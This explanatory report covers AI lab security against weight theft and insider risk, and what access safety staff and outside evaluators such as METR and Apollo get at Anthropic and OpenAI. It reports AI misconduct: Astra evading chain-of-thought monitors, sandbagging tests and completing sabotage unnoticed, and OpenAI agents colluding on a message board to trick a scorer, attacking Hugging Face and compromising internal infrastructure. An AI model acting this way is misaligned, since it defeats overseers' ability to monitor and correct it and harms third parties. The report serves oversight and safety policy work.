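Anthropic regards its limits on outbound data as the more experimental measure. They restrict how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights, which makes large files slow to steal. A hypothetical two-terabyte model could be copied out in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, perhaps before anyone had read the alert. At 10 megabits per second, it would take more than 18 days. Anthropic described its first limits as preliminary and hoped to lower them until a thief could hardly finish before being detected. Such limits give almost no protection to smaller secrets. A 500-kilobyte document on the model's architecture would pass through the slower connection in less than half a second.

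The third part is hardened devices. Anthropic's laptops run only software on an approved list, which blocks much ordinary malware, and the company buys hardware from vetted suppliers. It also plants honeypots, which are decoys that no honest user has a reason to touch. Its earlier plans included fake model weights that would expose anyone who opened them, whether they worked at the company or had broken in.

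Many of these measures deal with outsiders and insiders at once, but not equally well.

| Control | Against an outside attacker | Against an insider |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person authorisation | One stolen account is not enough | One employee cannot act alone, but two can cooperate, or one can mislead the other |
| Outbound data limits | Slow down copying after a break-in | Slow down copying of weights, but not of documents or ideas |
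| Approved software and security keys | Block much malware and make stolen passwords less useful | Help little, because the insider has a working device and key |
| Compartments | Limit what a stolen account can reach | Keep a project from employees outside it, but not from its members |
| Staff screening and monitoring for unusual activity | May reveal a stolen account by its behaviour | May reveal misuse, unless it looks like normal work |

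The hardest case is an employee whose job gives them a good reason to request access. Anthropic defines "sophisticated insiders" by their permissions, not their skill, as people who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or who can request time-limited access to them. In May 2025, the month it activated the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic amended its policy to exclude all such insiders from the standard's scope. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Two-party control still constrains these employees, but the standard no longer requires Anthropic to show that it would stop them.

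Critics have asked how far the exclusion reaches. The online post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that the standard covers corporate espionage teams, and argues that these include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose computers run Anthropic's models. Anthropic requires outside partners to match its controls, including protection against insiders. Much of the dispute depends on how the standard treats a cloud company's technician who can physically reach a machine but has no authority to open the weights. Under the published wording, the technician could be either an insider outside the standard's scope or part of an espionage team within it.

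By August 2026, Anthropic publicly listed ten main controls on model weights. According to ai.rud.is, they included the measures from 2025, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, and a block on privileged operations from unapproved locations. The controls still did not cover insiders with access or state attackers using novel methods, and Anthropic acknowledged that no frontier developer, itself included, could reliably stop them. Anthropic also redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which, so outsiders cannot tell how far to trust any one control.

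### Security levels

Whether a company's controls are enough depends on who is trying to get in. RAND's report proposed a common scale for judging this, based partly on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It catalogues the ways an attacker could reach the weights, sorts attackers by capacity and sets out five security levels, each with a benchmark system of measures. RAND wanted companies and governments to be able to discuss security in the same terms without publishing every detail of a company's defences. RAND's Security Level 3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 belong to different scales.

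RAND also recommended that companies urgently keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights, and set up insider threat programmes. It judged that most of its urgent measures were feasible within about a year and that frontier companies had not yet fully implemented them. Protecting an internet-connected model against the most capable states was not feasible in 2024, and the necessary measures might take about another five years to develop.

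RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

Anthropic has since tested isolated networks, one of RAND's more advanced ideas, according to its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2026 the company doubted they would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments, without the physical security to match, to find out how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It also aims, by January 2027, to keep central records of all its critical development work and to use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". The deleted jobs show why the searches cover AI insiders. An agent working with an employee's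 permissions can do much of what the employee can do, faster and sometimes without the employee's knowledge.

### How much a smaller group helps

A simple calculation supports RAND's advice to reduce the number of people with access. If each of *n* people who hold a secret has an independent probability *p* of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table assumes a *p* of 0.1% for illustration.

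| Holders | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 18.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |

If each person has a 99.9% chance of keeping a secret for a year, a group of a thousand will more likely than not leak it within that year. The risk also grows with time, so if 50 people hold the secret for five years, the chance of a leak is about 22%.

Employees differ in how likely they are to leak. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 holders each have a 5% chance of leaking in a year, because they are careless, angry or in debt, and the other 990 each have a 0.05% chance. The average is still about 0.1%, and the chance of at least one leak in a year is still about 63%. If the company then cuts the group to 50, the yearly chance depends on who stays. It falls to 2.5% if none of the ten remain, about 12% if two do, and 41% if all ten do. A company that admits only its most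 senior or most overworked people may keep the ones most likely to leak. Screening can help, but people's circumstances change after they join.

People also do not leak independently. One phishing campaign can catch several employees, and one unpopular decision can anger a whole team. If the individual rates stay the same, this clustering makes a year with at least one leak less likely than the formula suggests, because several leaks fall in the same year. In the extreme case, where everyone leaks together or nobody does, the chance for 1,000 holders is only 0.1%, although such a leak would be much worse. But the individual rates would probably not stay the same, because a member of a large group may feel less responsible for the secret and investigators would have more trouble identifying the source.

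The rate also depends on the kind of information. Engineers may reveal a design idea by accident, but they are very unlikely to leak terabytes of weights that way. Two-person authorisation also affects the rate. If a theft required two willing thieves, and each person had an independent 0.1% chance of being one, the chance that a given pair could carry it out would be one in a million. But a thief can also succeed if the second person simply believes their reason for needing access, as busy colleagues often do.

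The figures therefore support keeping groups small, but they cannot show whether 50 is the right number, which depends partly on what the people left out would have contributed.

### What the limits cost

The same formula can estimate part of the loss. Suppose a project's results contain an error, and each engineer has a 5% chance of recognising it. The chance that at least one engineer does is about 40% in a group of 10 and more than 99% in a group of 100. These figures also assume independence, and colleagues with the same training often miss the same things. Still, the people who could best correct a mistake, perhaps because they made it themselves on another project last year, may be outside the compartment.

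Compartments can also lead to duplicated work. Say one team discovers in March that its software for scoring tests counts some failures as successes. A second team, in another compartment, uses a copy of the software and doesn't find the fault until June. The two teams have done the same investigation, and the second has spent three months making decisions based on wrong results. Neither team broke a rule, and the second could not have known that the first had already found the fault.

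Companies have published little about how large these drawbacks are. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that higher security standards for its research environments had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It was describing defences against increasingly capable models, so the remark is weak evidence about the drawbacks of tents. Anthropic built its prototypes to measure lost productivity, so they could produce better evidence, but its October update gives no figure.

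Access limits can hinder employees without their knowledge. Employees who don't know that a test result exists can't appeal for access or ask for a summary, and they may assure colleagues in good faith that nobody has run the test. This matters especially for safety staff, whose conclusions may depend on the missing result.

Companies can ease the problem without giving all staff access to every file. Anthropic gives all full-time employees the unredacted version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, including passages it removed from the public version to protect intellectual property and its defences. A company could also keep an internal register that lists a neutral code name, a broad subject and a contact person for each project. The register would reveal that a project exists, which may itself be sensitive, but an employee with a relevant question would at least know whom to ask.

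## What safety staff need to see

Safety staff often need material from several projects to answer one question about a model. They may need little beyond the model itself to test whether it can write malware, but to find out why it cheats, they will probably have to learn how other teams trained it. Those teams may work in compartments that the safety staff cannot access.

### What each task requires

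The table covers six common tasks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use.

| Task | Confidential material | What staff cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | The unreleased model, including a version without its usual refusals | Whether a low score reflects the model's limits or its refusals |
| Alignment tests | Training data, practice tasks and the rules for rewarding the model | Whether the model behaves well generally or only in situations like those in its training |
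| Monitoring research | Full chains of thought, the architecture, and records of what the training rewarded | Why a monitor misses misbehaviour, and whether the next model will be harder to monitor |
| Incident investigation | Complete agent logs, the agents' permissions and staff messages from the time | What caused the incident and whether it could happen again |
| Safety cases | The results of the other tests, the security controls and their known gaps | Whether each step of the argument holds for this model |
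| Advice on release | Test results with their caveats, planned safeguards, launch date and intended users | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable for this release |

Capability tests require the least access to a company's secrets, because testers mostly need only to query the model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework. The company based the finding on recent internal test results and expert assessments.

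Alignment testers also need to see the training data, because a model may respect one limit and ignore another. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives an example from the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents refrained from manipulating people but took other actions outside their task. Testers who knew which limits the training had covered could have looked for gaps between them. Without the training data, they might have checked only the limits the model had practised, and passed it.

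Incident investigators rely on the logs, and especially on the models' written reasoning. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together the Hugging Face attack, according to Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*

Safety cases draw on all this work. Schulz (2025) proposes one for models that reason in writing. The developer has to show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities when it works without a chain of thought, and that monitors can detect any dangerous capability that the chain of thought makes possible. The developer cannot show the second without knowing how much of its reasoning the model writes down.

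### Whether harmful reasoning would show

Suppose a safety researcher wants to know whether a monitor would catch a model that planned to sabotage its task. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one model to read the chain of thought of another, o3-mini, and look for cheating on coding tasks. They found that this could work far better than watching only o3-mini's actions and outputs. The researcher has to find out whether the result also holds for a new model, which engineers may have built differently.

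The architecture matters because it limits how much a model can work out before it writes something. In a standard model, information passes upward through a stack of layers, and the model writes a token (a word or part of a word) at the top. To reason for longer, the model has to write down an intermediate step and feed the text back in at the bottom, so long plans tend to leave a written trace.

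A looped model sends its intermediate results through the same group of layers several times before it writes anything. Each pass is a form of reasoning, but people cannot read what goes from one pass to the next. If a 100-layer model runs 20 of its layers ten times instead of once, its longest unwritten chain of calculation grows from 100 steps to 280. Researchers call this length the model's opaque serial depth. A high figure means the model could do a lot of hidden reasoning, but it does not establish that the reasoning is harmful.

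Other designs can remove evidence. Kahn describes Prefix Sliding, a method that keeps the original prompt and the last several thousand tokens of reasoning but discards many of the tokens in between.

Such design details are worth a lot of money. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Hidden reasoning is also harder for rivals to copy through distillation. A rival would most want to know which layers repeat and how often, and a safety researcher needs the same details to estimate how much reasoning the model does without writing it down.

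Training can lead a model to hide its reasoning even if the architecture stays the same. A model rewarded only for its results has no direct incentive to disguise its chain of thought. If the company also penalises suspicious sentences there, the model may learn to omit them and keep cheating. For this reason OpenAI has tried not to supervise its models' reasoning. According to Pachocki, it hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users mainly to protect it from such training pressure, and secondarily to prevent distillation. To check whether a company has kept to this rule, a researcher would have to see what its training rewarded and penalised, and companies guard their training methods too.

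Researchers described these weaknesses well before Astra. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues) called the ability to monitor written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". Pachocki was one of its roughly forty authors. The paper asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results and limitations, and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). In a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said the most worrying prospect was probably a move to architectures that do more of their reasoning internally. OpenAI took up part of the request in *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), which introduced a metric and a broad set of tests.

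### What happened with Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology site The Information reported that Astra used a looped design. Two days later OpenAI released the model, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

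OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid messages inside ordinary-looking text, and took this as a sign that the danger might be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared to previous models.

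The same overview reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, as OpenAI believes. But if the flags came from monitors that rely on the chain of thought, part of the difference could be due to the monitors missing more of Astra's misbehaviour. A researcher could test this by checking the actions in a sample of unflagged tasks, which would require the full logs.

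The cause of the decline was also in dispute. Pachocki called The Information's reporting "confused", and he and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", and his essay gives three. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs, much of which the company has to supervise. They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, also makes them smarter without written reasoning.

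Outsiders could observe some of the effects. According to TNW, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics problems "entirely in its head". That fits both Pachocki's point about pretraining and the looped design, so outsiders cannot determine the cause from this observation.

Researchers could separate the two by training a pair of smaller models that differ only in the loop, then comparing how well a monitor reads them. They would need the design, the training recipe and a lot of computing power, and few people outside OpenAI could have all three. According to the letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak worked on finding the root cause of the drop before his dismissal.

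Pachocki does not estimate how much each of his three causes contributed to the decline, but the answer would affect what OpenAI should do next. If looping caused much of it, the company could use less looping. If pretraining did, even a model with a standard architecture would be harder to monitor, and OpenAI would have to rely more on other methods, such as training monitors to read a model's internal activity directly. Pachocki supports work on such methods.

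### How findings reach executives and the board

People with the power to stop a release rarely run the tests, so they depend on reports. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, sets out who receives each report.

| Reader | What they receive | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| At least 200 employees | The final report without redactions | Object if the public version leaves out something important |
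| All regular-clearance staff | A minimally redacted report | Raise concerns about what they can read |
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The report and the internal feedback on it | Approve the report and make the final decision on development and release |
| Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The report, the feedback and the executives' decision | Oversee the decision, and in some cases approve the report |
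| Public | A redacted report that discloses each redaction | Judge the published reasoning |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust usually receive the report after the two executives have approved it. The board and the trust must approve it themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

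Internal feedback accompanies the report, so a researcher's objection can reach the board even if the chief executive rejects it. But staff can object only to what they have read. Anthropic may redact technical details of its models and training methods from the version for regular-clearance staff, and a researcher who studies monitorability needs those details. The policy guarantees how many people receive the full report but doesn't specify their jobs, so this researcher may not be one of them.

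The 200 readers of the full report are an important check on what Anthropic hides. The policy requires an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if the report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, calls that threshold a very high bar. Executives, the board or the trust decide whether a report counts as significantly redacted, and a reader of the full text can tell them if they have misjudged it.

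OpenAI sends advice up through fewer people. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations on safeguards, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to revise the framework in August 2026, so the details may change.

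Findings can lose their caveats as staff pass them to senior managers. A director considering Astra's release would need to know that the model could evade OpenAI's monitors, and that the evidence came largely from tests that instructed it to do so. The director would be too relaxed about the release if a summary left out the first fact, and might think Astra had been evading monitors in ordinary work if it left out the second.

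### Documented cases and general complaints

Companies have described at least two cases in which safety work lacked something it needed, and neither involved a refusal to share a secret. In one, an AI agent deleted jobs on Anthropic's computing cluster, and investigators could not confirm what it had intended. Nobody had logged the session, so wider access would not have helped them.

The other case followed OpenAI's decision to require its strictest security for all work on Astra. In August 2026 a significant number of training runs, evaluations and other workloads were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work, which implies that some of it was waiting. This is good evidence that security can delay safety research, but the delay was to researchers' use of computers and models. They may have had all the information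 they wanted.

The complaints from OpenAI's dismissed researchers are more general. They warn in their letter that "fear and unclear rules" hold back safety work, but they do not identify a document that a safety researcher requested and could not get. Korbak told colleagues he feared that METR would not get enough access to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but METR is an outside evaluator.

Some evidence suggests that these researchers had considerable access. Korbak could hardly have investigated Astra's decline without information about how OpenAI had made the model. Safety staff could evidently also raise concerns about opaque designs with the people who made the decisions. According to Hindustan Times, Balesni shared a link to Greenblatt's proposal against such designs in a company Slack channel of two dozen staff, including Pachocki.

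Public complaints are a poor measure of how often companies refuse safety staff access to information. A researcher who describes a refused document may breach confidentiality, and others never learn what they are missing. Companies could provide better evidence by publishing how many access requests they receive from safety staff, how many they refuse and how long they take to answer.

### The argument for broad access by default

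Under broad access, safety staff may open any material relevant to a model's safety unless the company has a specific reason to withhold it. One argument for broad access is that nobody knows in advance which information will matter. For example, the cause of Astra's decline could lie in the loop, the rewards or the pretraining, and different teams may handle each. The argument is weaker for routine capability tests, where a tester can usually list what she needs before starting.

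Supporters also argue that safety staff should see a design early, while it is still easy to change. *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), from the nonprofit Redwood Research, makes this point about architectures that would be too hard to monitor. Once a company has spent months training a large model, it has a strong incentive to release it. But early access would also expose many promising ideas that never become products. Redwood's proposal partly avoids this problem by covering research prototypes only when they are roughly as capable as the best public models of six months earlier.

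Another premise is that people outside a project will notice problems that its members miss or play down. This is plausible, because the members have deadlines and may have argued for the design themselves. But outsiders need time and background knowledge to understand what they read. Two safety researchers who spend a month studying a design may find more problems than a hundred colleagues who have access to the file but never open it.

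Finally, the argument depends on the benefits outweighing the added risk of a leak. If each holder has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, as assumed earlier, adding 30 safety researchers to a group of 50 raises the yearly chance of a leak from 4.9% to 7.7%. The real increase could be larger, because safety staff often talk to outsiders for work and may feel a duty to disclose something they consider dangerous.

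Companies are likely to give too much weight to the risk of leaks. A leaked design costs the company money directly, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. An executive who considers only the company's own losses will therefore restrict safety staff's access more than the public would want.

### The argument for narrow access by request

Under narrow access, safety staff ask for specific material and explain why they need it. The strongest reason for this rule is that a company cannot take back a leaked design. A leak could also make AI less safe, because rivals might copy an efficient design that hides reasoning. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies adopting and extending the technique. Pachocki feared that confused reporting would start "a race into unmonitorability", and the dismissed researchers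 wrote that The Information's article had undermined their work on limits between companies. Someone who cares only about safety may therefore want the design kept secret.

Companies would find it difficult to agree on such limits in complete secrecy, though. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with "thoughtful technical specifications". Companies can hardly write such specifications without telling one another something about the designs they want to limit.

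Defenders of narrow access also claim that most safety work requires only a small part of a secret. For example, a researcher might learn a model's opaque serial depth without seeing the rest of the design. Redwood recommends this metric but acknowledges that if AI agents share parts of their internal memory, they might communicate in ways people cannot read while the depth hardly changes. A researcher given only the number would miss this and might not know to ask about it.

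Safety staff who have to request access may not get a quick or fair decision. Approvers have a reason to refuse, because they may be blamed for a leak if they grant access but will rarely be blamed for a danger that nobody found. If the approver works on the project in question, a researcher who explains her suspicion also gives the project's managers a chance to prepare a defence before she has seen any evidence.

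In the note about the dismissals, reproduced by Financial Express, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the company could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". Engineers may speak more openly about a flawed design if they know few people will hear of it. But they also need to trust safety staff enough to tell them about the flaw, and treating every request as suspicious could discourage that.

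### Designs in between

A company could place cleared safety staff inside every compartment. They would see everything the project's engineers see and share only their conclusions with colleagues elsewhere. Safety staff would then not have to request information whose existence is kept secret from them. But a safety researcher who works with one team every day may come to share its hopes for the model, and will not know whether another team has already found the same fault.

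A central safety group with access to all projects could compare them, but each member would know much more than a researcher assigned to one project. Suppose a company has 20 secret projects. With two safety researchers in each, 40 people would know one project apiece. In a central group of five, each person would know all 20. If everyone is equally likely to leak, and a leaker reveals everything they know, the central group would expose two and a half times as many projects on average. The company might accept this risk for a few very experienced people and use staff embedded in each project for the daily work.

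Summary measures can reduce how many people need to see a model's full design. Redwood suggests that companies report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, including internal prototypes, and that outsiders verify the reports by interviewing employees, who could also alert them to false claims. The outsiders would not have to see the architecture. A company could do the same internally by having a cleared researcher check the figure for colleagues outside the compartment.

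Another useful measure is how well a model solves problems when it cannot write out its reasoning. Redwood proposes comparing changes in this ability with changes in the model's overall ability. If a new training method greatly improved the first but barely affected the second, safety staff would have a specific reason to ask for details of the method. Staff with access to the model can run this comparison without seeing its architecture.

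Broad access for safety staff seems the better default for test results and incident logs, which are hard to summarise without losing detail that an investigator needs. The case for using embedded staff and summary measures instead is stronger for full architectures, because even a short description can give a rival enough information.

Even embedded staff need a way to send a warning out of the compartment. A warning such as "this design will make the model harder to monitor" reveals something about the design, so a project manager could use confidentiality to block it. The company would have to let embedded staff take the warning and the evidence for it directly to the people who decide on release, without the manager's permission.

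## What outside evaluators are allowed to see

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents working on separate cybersecurity tasks used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that the most common reason in their chains of thought was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

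OpenAI wrote its own report on the attack and also let three outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked under contract to METR. They took no payment from OpenAI.

### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

OpenAI first invited the investigators to its San Francisco headquarters for two days, starting on 29 July, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express. It invited them back twice to deal with unanswered questions, for a total of six days by mid-August. They could read the agents' logs only in the offices, and they stayed until ten each night. Cotra said that their view of the incident changed "in big ways" during that time. They didn't learn how the agents had organised themselves until the last day, so a two-day inquiry would probably have missed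 it.

According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators had a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run and including its raw chain of thought. If all three people had worked 13 hours a day for all six days and read only the transcripts, they would have had about 11 minutes for each. AI models similar to those that had taken part in the attack did much of the reading, and Wijk said their analysis was often "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning.

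The investigators could not query the internal model behind most of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack and said that its own researchers could not use it either. With access, the investigators could have given the model the same task under different conditions to find out what made it cheat.

The agreement with OpenAI also limited the questions METR could examine. It covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the Hugging Face attack, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. It covered the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from the final week. OpenAI chose 26 June as the date a model first gained administrator access to an internal software store, but the terms did not let METR check whether this was the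 first time.

Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. OpenAI described both episodes at the Black Hat security conference, but the inquiry did not cover them. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem.

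METR's *Updates* page dates its proposal for such inquiries to 28 July, the day before the investigators arrived. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to ask what "motives" drove an agent's misbehaviour and how those motives arose from training and deployment. The transcripts helped with the first question, but answering the second would have required information about how OpenAI had trained the model.

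Inside OpenAI, Korbak had also feared that the investigators would get too little access. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the collaboration set "an important precedent for the industry" and that the company would use what it had learned to better support future investigations. The two extensions are evidence of good faith, since OpenAI could have refused them, but the investigation still did not cover the later compromise.

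### What access consists of

The inquiry gave its investigators detailed records but little time and no access to the main model. Other evaluators have been able to test the model but have seen few records. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the model's raw chain of thought, a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. An evaluator can measure a model's abilities this way, but has to rely on the company's answers about how staff use and monitor it.

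For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR needed both because a capable agent is less dangerous if someone is likely to catch it.

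Internal documents can also reveal disagreement within a company. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it received an unredacted copy and a draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and it interviewed key employees. A draft review may show an evaluator weaknesses that the company's own staff found in the report. However, if the company selects the documents, it can leave out one that the evaluator does not know to request.

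An evaluator with access to internal systems can look for such documents without asking for them. OpenAI tried a version of this from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises".

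While this pilot overlapped with the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI was showing its internal code to the pilot's small team and limiting the inquiry's small team to certain dates and questions. Worries about leaks therefore cannot fully explain the inquiry's narrow terms. Investigating a recent breach also carries legal and reputational risks that a planned test does not.

Talking to staff helps evaluators learn what to look for. Employees "help you find your blind spots", Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR. Employees may be less open if the company chooses who speaks or finds out what they said. In October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately.

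Internal messages can be even more revealing, because employees didn't expect an evaluator to read them. An investigator could learn from a chat channel that an engineer had warned about a fault weeks before an incident, and who had replied. But the same channel may contain customers' names, legal advice and gossip about colleagues, which the company can't easily remove without reading everything.

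### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

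The instruction to staff may matter more than the laptops, because it lets METR hear about problems it would not have known to ask about.

Excluding architecture leaves a significant gap. METR can test whether a Claude model is hard to monitor, but if it is, METR may need Anthropic's approval to find out whether the architecture is the cause.

According to Clubic, METR's embedded team also has to keep its work secret from other METR researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects. In autumn 2026, METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. If researchers outside the embedded team wrote those reviews, they could not have used what the team was learning at the time.

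Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer. The company admits the parallel is imperfect. Most importantly, a bank cannot normally send its examiners away, while METR is at Anthropic by agreement.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The third gives evaluators employee-like access with similar publication rights, and METR is so far the only one in it.

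SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access afterwards. This gradual approach lets the company see how an evaluator handles a little confidential information before sharing more. But it also gives first-tier evaluators who want more access a reason not to annoy Anthropic.

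### OpenAI's terms for four assessors

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire a different task each. thezvi quotes the terms at length.

Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, is sending a team of six for four months. It will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls.
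- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, records of how staff intervened in training, and behaviour its monitors have flagged. It will also make researchers available to explain the material.

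According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create security risks or expose intellectual property. OpenAI could seriously hinder assessment of the fourth claim if it withheld a model's architecture to protect intellectual property.

METR's first assignment covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR can query relevant checkpoints and examine the model's attempts at tasks and the run's monitoring records. It sets its own priorities within those limits. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The two organisations tentatively agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors but did not settle its scope.

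Transluce has six weeks to examine the tests OpenAI uses for alignment after post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. It will look at how good the tests are and what they miss. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release a model.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its researchers will help monitor training runs and debug unwanted behaviour. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which led thezvi to compare the arrangement to contract work. The work may make the models safer, but it differs from checking the company's claims on the public's behalf.

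The table compares these agreements with the earlier arrangements.

| Arrangement | Time and place | Models, records and systems | Staff and messages | Choice of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Remote access before release | Final model, a version without safeguards, raw chain of thought | Written answers to a questionnaire | METR used its own set of tasks |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | Six days in OpenAI's offices | Board messages and about 1,300 transcripts; no access to the main model | Conversations that OpenAI arranged | Agreement set the topics and dates |
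| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Three weeks, with escorts on site | Internal code and documentation | Some technical staff | Limited to the monitoring system |
| METR at Anthropic | Office space and company hardware from October 2026 | Tools like those of internal risk assessors; no architecture or customer data | Anthropic encourages staff to share | METR assesses risks, incidents and practices |
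| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Pre-approved staff; no Slack | Four agreed claims |
| METR at OpenAI | First phase covers one training run | Checkpoints, attempts at tasks and monitoring records from that run | No Slack | METR sets priorities within the run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a second visit intended | Selected models, alignment tests and safety case documents | Pre-approved researchers; no Slack | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests |
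| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | Internal models and systems, for interpretability | No Slack | Monitoring, debugging and alignment in training |

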